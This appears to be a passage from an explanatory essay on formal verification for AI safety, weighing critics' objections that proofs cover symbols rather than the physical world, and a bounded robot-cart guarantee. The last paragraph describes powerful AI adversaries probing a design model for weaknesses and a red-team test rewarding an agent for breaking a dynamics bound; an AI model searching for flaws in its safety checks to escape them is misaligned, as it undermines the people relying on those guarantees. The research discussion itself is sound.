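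The doubters' best argument is that proofs apply to symbols, and somebody still has to connect the symbols to the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its landing software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. One analysis cited in the essay found that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing. The essay predicts, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behavior over short periods. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers must still convince others that it matches reality.

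The cart's guarantee is the limited kind that the essay concedes, but it could still be useful. Many of the doubters' hardest cases, such as predicting how a new virus affects a human body, lie far outside any bounded domain. A reader commented on the essay that the proposal is to check narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain known pathogens. But the doubters' objection also applies inside a fenced robot cell, where someone still has to show that no push exceeds 5 newtons.

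Omohundro expects powerful AI adversaries to look for weaknesses in the design model, so ordinary test runs are poor evidence for such a bound. A more demanding test would run an agent on the real robot at low speed and reward it whenever the observed next state falls outside *F*(*s*, *a*). Each success would disprove the bound and show the designer which effect to add. If the agent kept failing, that would support the bound, but only against searches no stronger than the agent's.
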